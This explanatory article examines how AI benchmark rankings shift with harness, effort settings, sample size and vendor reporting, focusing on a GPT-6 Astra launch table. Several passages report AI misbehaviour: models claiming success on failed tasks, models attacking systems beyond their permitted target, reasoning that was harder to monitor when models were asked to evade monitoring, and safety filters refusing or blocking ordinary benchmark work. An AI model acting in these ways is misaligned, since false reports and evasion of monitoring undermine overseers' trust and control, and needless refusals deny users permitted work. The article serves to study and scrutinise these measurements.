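# Which AI model leads: how rankings of frontier models depend on the benchmark, the test setup and the length of the task

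## How AI models are compared on agent tasks

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and the company that built it usually announces it with a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a rule for scoring the results. Early benchmarks for language models were mostly lists of questions with known answers. Many newer ones consist of agent tasks, in which a model does a job on a computer over many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program or updating a company's sales records and emailing the right people. A model leads a benchmark if it has a higher reported score than every other model compared under the same conditions. In autumn 2026, benchmarks published within weeks of each other often had different leaders, in large part because of how the tests work.

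OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) supply most of the models at the top of these rankings. Each also tests its own models, which gives first-party results, while independent results come from other organizations. Epoch AI is a research institute that runs benchmarks and tracks scores over time. Artificial Analysis is a testing firm that publishes rankings, including an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations into one number. METR is a nonprofit evaluator best known for time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of task it can complete.

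### One task from start to finish

AutomationBench is a test of office work built and run by Zapier, which sells tools for linking business applications. In the example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the model gets its instructions in one message and can't ask questions. A deal with a customer, Meridian Corp, has closed. The model has to mark it as won, announce the win to the right team under the company's routing policy, confirm the customer's tier in a spreadsheet, convert currencies if necessary and check for open support escalations.

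Before each attempt, a program sets up the same small simulated company for every model, with deliberate traps in its records. The sales database contains three deals with very similar names. One spreadsheet lists two euro-to-dollar exchange rates and another lists two tiers for the customer; in both, only the newest row is valid. The routing policy is in an email, and the instructions give no hint of where to look.

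A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which consists of prompts, tools, memory and control code. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a simple harness with two tools. Search takes keywords and returns the five best matches from the technical documentation of 47 simulated applications. Execute sends a request to one of those applications, in the form a programmer would use for the real product, and returns the reply. At each step, the model writes one or more tool calls, and the harness runs them and shows it the results. This repeats until the model stops or, rarely, reaches the 50-step limit. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 12.6 steps and 29.8 calls per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.8 steps and 35.4 calls.

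In a successful Meridian run, the model marks the right €120,000 deal as won and converts it to $156,000 at the newer rate of 1.30. The newer tier is Enterprise, so under the policy the model must send the announcement to the executive team. It must also email the support escalation team because the customer's parent account has an open critical support case.

The grader decides whether an output passes, and it can be a program, a person or another model. Here it is a program that inspects the simulated company's data and ignores the model's closing message. It makes six checks: the right deal is closed, the two emails went out with the correct details, and three other teams received no announcement. Without the checks on those other teams, a model could pass by emailing everybody. A run must meet all six checks to pass. Zapier also records the fraction of checks met, a form of partial credit,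 but leaves it out of the ranking. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it passes, out of more than 600 that Zapier keeps private.

### How this differs from an exam

An exam question needs a prompt, a response and an answer key, but an agent changes its surroundings as it works. Its mistakes can therefore spread and compound, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A model that had a 98% chance of getting each step right and never repaired an error would complete only about 55% of 30-step tasks. Models do repair errors, and agent benchmarks partly measure how reliably they do so.

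Models can also report success on tasks they failed. Shepard and Salimans found this in 72% of Opus's failures, 84% of GPT 5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. Often the model handled only some of the items on a list, such as a dozen emails, then wrote a summary as if it had finished.

Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The same model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published scientific results. The grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and some task descriptions were ambiguous. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

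### SWE-bench and saturation

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the first widely used agent benchmark for software, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report or feature request along with the project's code, and must write a patch. The grader then runs the project's own tests. At least one of them fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and a median of 51 others check that the rest of the program still works. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It was hardly an agent by later standards, because a search program picked out some files and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt. Later harnesses let the model open files, run commands and try again.

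In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a sample of the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. It released the 500 tasks that passed under the name SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with the best open-source harness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

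By then SWE-bench Verified was close to saturation, meaning that top models scored too high for the test to separate them. This can happen well short of 100%. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not memorized any answers would probably stall near 84%. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the human-written fixes from memory, evidently because the fixes were in their training data. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's page of its own SWE-bench Verified results is now labeled "Flawed".

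METR (2026) paid maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review patches from Epoch AI's runs, and found that the maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the automated grader.

### Three things a lead can mean

A row on an agent leaderboard usually describes an agent system, meaning a model together with its harness. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) counts the tools, the stopping rule and the resource budget as part of what the row describes. So the most direct reading of first place is that the whole system did best on these tasks. That may be all someone needs to know to choose between finished products for similar tasks.

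To show that a model is the best whatever the harness, a tester would have to run several models in each of several harnesses, since a change of harness can reorder the models. Zapier gives every model the same harness, which establishes their order for that harness only. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference in terms of signal and error. If a model works unusually well with one harness, that advantage is signal for a buyer of the combined system and belongs in the score, but it is error for someone ranking the models themselves.

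A ranking can also show which model is best for a kind of work, but only if its tasks represent that work. Zapier splits its leaderboard by department. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Neon was first or joint first in sales, marketing, operations and finance, Gemini 4 Carbon was first in customer support, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was first in human resources. A benchmark's tasks can be narrower than its name suggests. "SWE" stands for software engineering, but Epoch AI reports that around 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are fixes that an experienced engineer could complete in under an hour.

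### Effort settings and safety classifiers

Frontier models generally have effort settings, which control how much a model may reason about a task, and so how much time and money it uses. A model's name therefore doesn't fully identify what a tester ran. GPT 5.4 at high effort passed 7.6% of the tasks in Shepard and Salimans, at $1.93 per task; with reasoning switched off, it passed 1.2%, at $0.19 per task. Hardy and colleagues treat each effort setting as a separate model. But more effort doesn't always raise the score. Zapier lists Gemini 4 Neon's best result in operations at its low setting.

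Many models also run behind a safety classifier, a filter that blocks some requests, and a benchmark may count a blocked request as a failure. The filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 blocked requests so often on AutomationBench that Zapier published a combined entry, in which another Anthropic model, Opus 5, took over the blocked steps. Opus 5 handled 260 of the 657 tasks. The combined entry scored 31.4%, and Zapier leaves it out of the department rankings because it is not directly comparable.

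### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and model A passes 58 while model B passes 56. The tasks are a sample from all the tasks of that kind that the makers of the benchmark might have written, and a different sample would have given different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formula for pass-or-fail tasks:

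standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks passed and n the number of tasks. For model A this is √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 5 points, and for model B it is about the same. Treating the two sets of results as independent, one gets the standard error of the difference by squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the root, which comes to about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap. Here it runs from B being ahead by about 12 points to A being ahead by about 16.

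For a 2-point gap to exceed chance at the usual 95% level, the standard error of the difference has to fall from 7 points to about 1. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so this takes about 47 times as many tasks, or roughly 4,700. Even with that many, a true 2-point gap would go undetected about half the time, because the measured gap would come out below 2 points. By the sample-size formula in Miller, a tester needs about 9,600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

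Running both models on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task lowers these numbers. Tasks that both models pass or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores, and there are many of these because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that pairing usually cuts the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) to about half of what it would be if the models' results were independent. That would reduce the 4,700 tasks to about 2,350. In the 100-task example, one model would pass and the other fail on about 49 tasks if their results were independent, but on only about 24 under Wang's rule of thumb. Model A would have passed 13 of those 24 and model B 11, a split that 24 coin tosses could easily produce.

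Pairing results by task reduces the variance of the score difference less when the models pass different tasks. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led AutomationBench with 9.9%, against 9.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Shepard and Salimans found that each model failed about 70% of the tasks the other passed. With so little overlap, pairing lowers the variance by only about a fifth. On 600 tasks, the standard error of the difference is then about 1.5 points, five times the lead.

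Zapier notes that scores typically vary by no more than 1% from run to run. That figure measures what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation in what a model does when it repeats the same tasks. It excludes data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks and remains no matter how many times the model repeats them. A model that passes half of 600 tasks still has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

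Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. Agent tasks are expensive to write and run, and Wang notes that the leading agent benchmarks often have fewer. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, has under 100, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. Huang compared every pair of the ten highest-scoring systems on SWE-bench Verified, giving equal weight to each of the benchmark's 12 projects. One system ranked above another only if it led by at least 2 points and chance could not explain the gap. In 39 of the 45 pairs, neither system met that standard.

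## OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and includes 40 rows of results. The columns are Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's latest model at the time, so the claim depends most on how Astra compares with it. Fable 5.1 has a score in 17 of the 40 rows. Astra did better in 15 of those, including all five that concern coding, and worse in two. These are the 12 rows outside coding:

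| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | office work in business applications | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| BenchCAD | computer-aided design | 95.9% | 84.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | scientific work on the command line | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | 93.7% |
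| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions from many fields | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | health care | 63.4% | 58.1% |
| ExploitGym | turning known software flaws into working attacks | 42.4% | 30.4% |
| Internal computer use safety benchmark (lower is better) | unintended harm while operating a computer | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 95.0% | 90.0% |
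| ARC-AGI-1 | easier abstract puzzles | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | composite index | 61.2 | 65.7 |

### How firm the gaps are

Astra's 10-point lead on AutomationBench, Zapier's test of office work, is too large to be chance. With about 650 tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly 2.6 points, even without pairing the results by task. However, the 31.4% score that Astra beat matches Zapier's combined entry for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so Astra seems to have beaten two Anthropic models working together. OpenAI doesn't mention this in a footnote.

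Astra's lead on FrontierMath is about as wide but much less certain. Epoch AI runs this benchmark, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded its development. The percentages in the Tier 4 row fit a set of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36. If Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did, the models differ on only four problems, and two equally able models would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. If Fable 5.1 solved the problem that Astra missed, the models differ on six problems, which split five to one, and equally able models would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Neither result meets the usual 95% standard. OpenAI has better evidence of Astra's mathematical ability from new research, in which Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240.

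Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, so Astra's 7.8-point deficit there is more than five standard errors. Astra also scored below Fable 5 (63.8%) and Opus 5 (63.6%). These results and the composite index, where all three Claude models are ahead of Astra, are the main evidence in OpenAI's own table against the description "most intelligent". GPQA Diamond is weak evidence either way because all six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, close to saturation.

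### Blank cells

Fable 5.1 has no score in the other 23 rows, and 13 of those rows include only OpenAI models. In 12 of the 13, OpenAI compares Astra only with Sol, and in the remaining one it lists only Astra's score. A reader who looks for the highest number in each row will count these 13 rows as wins for Astra.

Some of the blanks in the table were not OpenAI's choice. Willison, a programmer who wrote about the launch on his weblog, noted that Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 result at the time. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and medicine benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions. Opus 5 is also missing from those three rows, but the footnote doesn't explain why.

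The launch page also calls Astra "the world's best computer use model". The table gives no score for Fable 5.1 in any of its three computer use rows. Among the rivals with scores, Opus 5 comes closest. It scored 55.5% against Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 70.2% against Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer.

The table leaves out at least one result that was unfavorable to Astra. Its row for Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index has no score for Fable 5.1, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70 to Astra's 67. Artificial Analysis may have published Fable 5.1's score too late for OpenAI to include it.

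### Internal benchmarks and the word "aligned"

Nine rows give results from benchmarks that OpenAI describes as internal. Other developers can't run these tests, and outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or representative. The internal tests matter most for the second half of OpenAI's claim. All six rows under the heading "Alignment" come from tests that OpenAI built or adapted, and Anthropic's models appear in only one of those rows.

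The computer use safety benchmark consists of what OpenAI describes as the hardest business scenarios, in which a model might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too broadly or delete data. OpenAI chose the tasks to draw out misbehavior. Astra caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases, against 9.5% for Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5, 18.3% for Fable 5 and 22.0% for Sol. OpenAI took some care to make the comparison fair. It ran the models in a generic harness built on the computer tools that OpenAI and Anthropic both offer to developers, and it switched off extra protections that its own customers normally get. Sol, OpenAI's previous model, came last, so the benchmark doesn't simply favor the company's products. But OpenAI ran this test on Astra during training and could have used the results to improve the model, which Anthropic had no opportunity to do with its own models.

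Another row reports a test that OpenAI built after its models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, during an incident involving ExploitGym. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced this fault from Sol to Astra, but the row has no Claude or Gemini score, so it can't show how Astra compares with other companies' models.

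OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark measures how often a model makes false claims about what it can do, whereas "hallucination" usually means a made-up fact. Astra made such claims in 4.2% of cases and Sol in 12.2%. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, according to TNW. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical documentation omits the number of items in the internal test, so no one outside the company can calculate a margin of error.

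OpenAI also reports a safety result that counts against Astra, but only in the text of the page, not in the table. In tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI says it takes the decline seriously.

### Choosing the rows and the runs

The launch-day version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opened with charts of five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. Astra leads all five. In the full table, 27 rows include a model from another company. Astra is alone in first place in 21 of them, ties for first in one and trails in five. That is a strong record, but the opening charts show none of the results where Astra ties or trails.

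The table omits some benchmarks and models. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI created. Meta has no column, although TNW reports that its Muse Spark 1.3 also ranked above Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Google's only entry, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has scores in eight rows.

OpenAI states below the table that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", so Astra's score can come from its highest effort setting in one row and a lower setting in the next. A customer who uses a single setting for all work would get somewhat lower scores overall. Taking the maximum also lets chance raise the reported scores. If six settings are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the six will be about 1.3 points too high on average. The rule applies to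 every column, but a model with results at six settings gains more from it than a rival with a published score at only one.

On ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI listed Astra's score as 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists before the launch and as 99.9% on the published page. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, measured the first score at Astra's "max" setting and the second at its "high" setting.

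### Modified tests and substituted models

Footnotes to the table describe departures from a standard run, and they don't all work in the same direction.

For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI used the offline set, a subset of the tasks that works without internet access. This makes runs easier to repeat but leaves out work on live websites. The score also includes partial credit. Anthropic had tested Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading, as it explained in the model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release), and OpenAI declined to use those results. The only Claude score in its table is for Opus 5, which the OSWorld 2.0 team reproduced under the official settings. This is the stricter choice, but it leaves Fable 5.1 out of the row. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points. If tasks were scored pass or fail, it would take well over a thousand of them to distinguish a gap of that size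 from chance, even with the two models compared task by task. Partial credit usually lowers that number.

The Claude scores in the BenchCAD row come from a version of the test that Anthropic modified in three ways. OpenAI mentions the modifications in a footnote that applies only to Claude, but the explanation is in the Fable 5.1 system card. Unless OpenAI made the same changes for Astra, 95.9% and 84.3% are scores on different versions of the benchmark, and the gap might be larger or smaller if both models were tested on the same one.

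OpenAI tested the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5. The score in Fable 5.1's column therefore comes from a combination of models, as it does on AutomationBench. The table has a footnote about this for HealthBench Professional but not for AutomationBench.

The cybersecurity rows include scores from versions of both companies' models with reduced safeguards. The ExploitGym scores under Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Mythos, Anthropic's name for the same models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards and without the benchmark's six-hour time limit, which it says made little difference. The comparison is a reasonable measure of what the underlying models can do, but not of what customers could buy in September, because the released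 version of Astra refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates an attack. The same limitation applies to Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, one of the headline results.

### Scores that changed after publication

Writing for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The largest change was on FrontierMath, where Fable 5.1 had 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day. Astra stayed at 97.6%, so its lead grew from about 10 points to about 20 and then shrank to about 15. OpenAI soon restored Fable 5.1's original score, and a few days later it raised Fable 5 from 87.8% to 90.2%, which made Fable 5 Astra's closest rival. On a set of 41 problems, each problem is worth 2.4 points, so Fable 5.1's scores correspond to 36 solved problems,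 then 32, then 34, and finally 36 again.

Other revisions raised Anthropic's scores on HealthBench Professional, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Opus 5. Astra's listed rate on the hallucination benchmark fell from 4.2% to 2%, then went back up. Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench, built from 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, went from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't use. It later restored the 5.5% figure, with a footnote attributing the low score to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns.

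OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, because the model and the test settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies that revise a score to report what they had changed in the assessment. The reversals, and the corrections in Anthropic's favor, are at least as consistent with disorder as with a deliberate plan. Either way, a 10-point gap in such a table can double and then return to its original size within days, even when the models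 stay the same.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors, and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover by trial what the shapes are, how they move and what counts as winning.

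ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* divides the ability behind this into four parts: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning a route to it. The foundation also tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

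The score measures efficiency as well as success. It compares an agent's actions on each level with the human baseline and combines the results across games. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.6 led with only 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reported in the trade magazine Research & Development World. In OpenAI's table, Astra has 99.9%, Opus 5 has 30.2% and Sol has 7.8%. In some text copies of the table, Sol's score looks like 17.8% because the number of a footnote to Astra's score runs into it. TNW gives the correct 7.8%, and Zeng and colleagues give the more exact 7.78%.

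### Two settings and a gap of 37 points

According to the footnote on Astra's score, OpenAI ran the model in its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra, identifies the two settings as retained reasoning and compaction.

A model plays one of these games through a long series of requests to its developer's servers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can write visible notes and carry them from one request to the next, but it loses the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves. A harness with retained reasoning keeps it. Compaction condenses a conversation that has grown too long, so the model can continue from the shorter version.

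ARC Prize, a foundation whose donors include AI companies, tested Astra both ways itself, so both scores are independent results. It used its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish and sends only to companies that agree to keep no data. It calls the harness with OpenAI's settings the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
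|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Every run with the adapter scored higher than every run without it, and cost less. Changing the effort level moved the score by as much as 45 points under the standard harness, but by only about 3 with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra reached 96.7% even at the effort level "none". The model should have little hidden reasoning to retain at that level, which suggests that much of the gain there came from keeping and condensing the conversation. ARC Prize didn't test the two settings separately, so this is only a guess.

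The comparison with humans also used the adapter. At max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. OpenAI's launch page quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, on the 96% figure, but the quotation doesn't mention the harness.

### Whether the comparison is fair

OpenAI has a good case for using the adapter. Its two settings are documented features of OpenAI's programming interface that any developer can turn on, and they aren't specific to ARC-AGI-3. A company that builds an agent on Astra would have little reason to discard the model's reasoning after each step. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. The 99.9% score with the adapter is a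 better guide to what Astra can do in practice than the 62.7% score without it.

The row does not compare the models under the same conditions. Sol's 7.8% comes from the standard harness, and Opus 5's 30.2% apparently does too, since ARC Prize began reporting adapter results with Astra. OpenAI had already run Sol with the two settings in July and said that they tripled its scores. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first. OpenAI had results for its older model under conditions much closer to Astra's, but it put the standard score in the table. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, and tripling the 13.3% that Sol scored on the public games, which anyone can try, gives about 40%. Both are far below Astra's 99.9%, so a fairer row would still have shown a very large improvement.

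TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. On the standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Astra's lead over Opus 5, the best rival in the row, is 32.5 points on that harness and almost 70 in OpenAI's table. In September, then, Astra led on both harnesses, but the change of harness roughly doubled its lead.

Older models had already come close to a perfect score with other harnesses. In July 2026 Zeng and colleagues reported 98.98% on the public games for a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% for Sol. In their harness, Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan its moves. When the score on a game was below 80, they ran the game again with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. These results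 make it hard to treat a score near 100% as unique to Astra, although Schema gives a model much more help than OpenAI's two settings do, and its developers measured the scores themselves, on public games.

ARC Prize now publishes both results, with labels. In its view, the standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model works with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It holds that a future AGI should solve the games with the standard harness.

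By December, the choice of harness affected which model ranked first. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that on the standard harness Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. A list of each model's best published score would put GPT-6.2 Astra first and Fable 5.2 last of the three. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2, so it is unclear which model would lead if all three kept their reasoning. The adapter also shrinks the gap between the OpenAI and Google models from 20.5 points to 2.5, because with it both score close to the maximum.

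### The GPT-6.2 Astra launch in November

OpenAI made narrower claims for its next launch. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by calling GPT-6.2 Astra a "new frontier model for your hardest projects" and promising better results with fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarizes the benchmark results, most of which pair a score with a cost. On Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points at less than a third of the cost. On a benchmark of legal assignments, it more than doubled the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2 at about a sixth of the cost. In its broadest claim, OpenAI ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above every other model for use by scientists.

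Including cost makes the comparisons more useful to buyers, and it also gives a model more ways to come out ahead. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. This time it noted that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks in which a fallback model replaced it.

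## Coding benchmarks that name different leaders

On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also calls it "the best model for software engineering to date". The results table has six coding rows, and three different models come first in them. One row is OpenAI's internal test of database migrations, where Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 63.9% to 57.8%. Other organizations built the benchmarks in the remaining five:

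| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 55.8% | 37.3% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 50.9% | 47.5% | 43.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% |
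| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | – | 65.1 | 61.2 |

Astra and Fable 5 each lead two of these rows, and Opus 5 leads one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a low-priced Google model, is within 0.3 points of first place on DeepSWE but trails every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by at least 18 points.

### What the benchmarks test

Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers the widest range of work. Its 66 tasks include software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by the coding company Cognition, describes a task in which the model must write a replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, that runs at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. The instructions state the requirements and describe the hidden grader's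 two checks, for correct results and for speed. Models work in a terminal with internet access and pass or fail each task as a whole. The time limit is eight hours per task, which frontier models rarely reach.

DeepSWE is closer to ordinary programming. It has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects, and Datacurve's *DeepSWE* lists the languages as TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have picked up the answers from the projects' public code. According to Epoch AI, the model has no internet access, and hand-written programs check how the software behaves, however it is implemented. The tasks are long. On the leaderboard that the Hacker News user theanonymousone shared in June 2026 in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, Fable 5 averaged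 88 steps and $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 averaged 82 steps and $7.23.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an Extended set of 150 tasks and a Main set of the hardest 100. Each task starts from a real issue in an open-source project. The model may use the internet, but a run scores zero if the model consults a source that contains the solution. The grader combines hidden tests with criteria from the project's maintainer, and a model that fails any essential criterion scores zero on the task.

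The Coding Agent Index is an equal-weight average of three benchmarks. In version 1.4, the one in OpenAI's table, these were DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 questions that a model answers by tracing how a program works. Version 1.4 was the fifth of eight versions that Artificial Analysis issued between May and November 2026. Later in September the firm switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, and in October it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* cautions that a higher index score doesn't make an agent the best for every kind of work.

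The benchmarks also use different harnesses. On the public DeepSWE leaderboard, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source harness, so the results come fairly close to comparing the models themselves. On Terminal-Bench, most models run in their own developer's coding product, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. FrontierCode uses a mixture of harnesses. Rankings on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode therefore compare agent systems, each made up of a model and its harness.

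### Leads of less than three points

Chance can explain every change of leader in the table. On FrontierCode Main, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Astra score within 0.2 points of each other. On DeepSWE, four models score within 1.4 points of each other, while the standard error of the difference between two models on 113 tasks is about 4 points, even with the results paired by task. Fable 5.1 trails Astra by 6.7 points, which is only about one and a half standard errors. On the Coding Agent Index, the standard error is probably about 2 points, twice Opus 5's lead over Astra.

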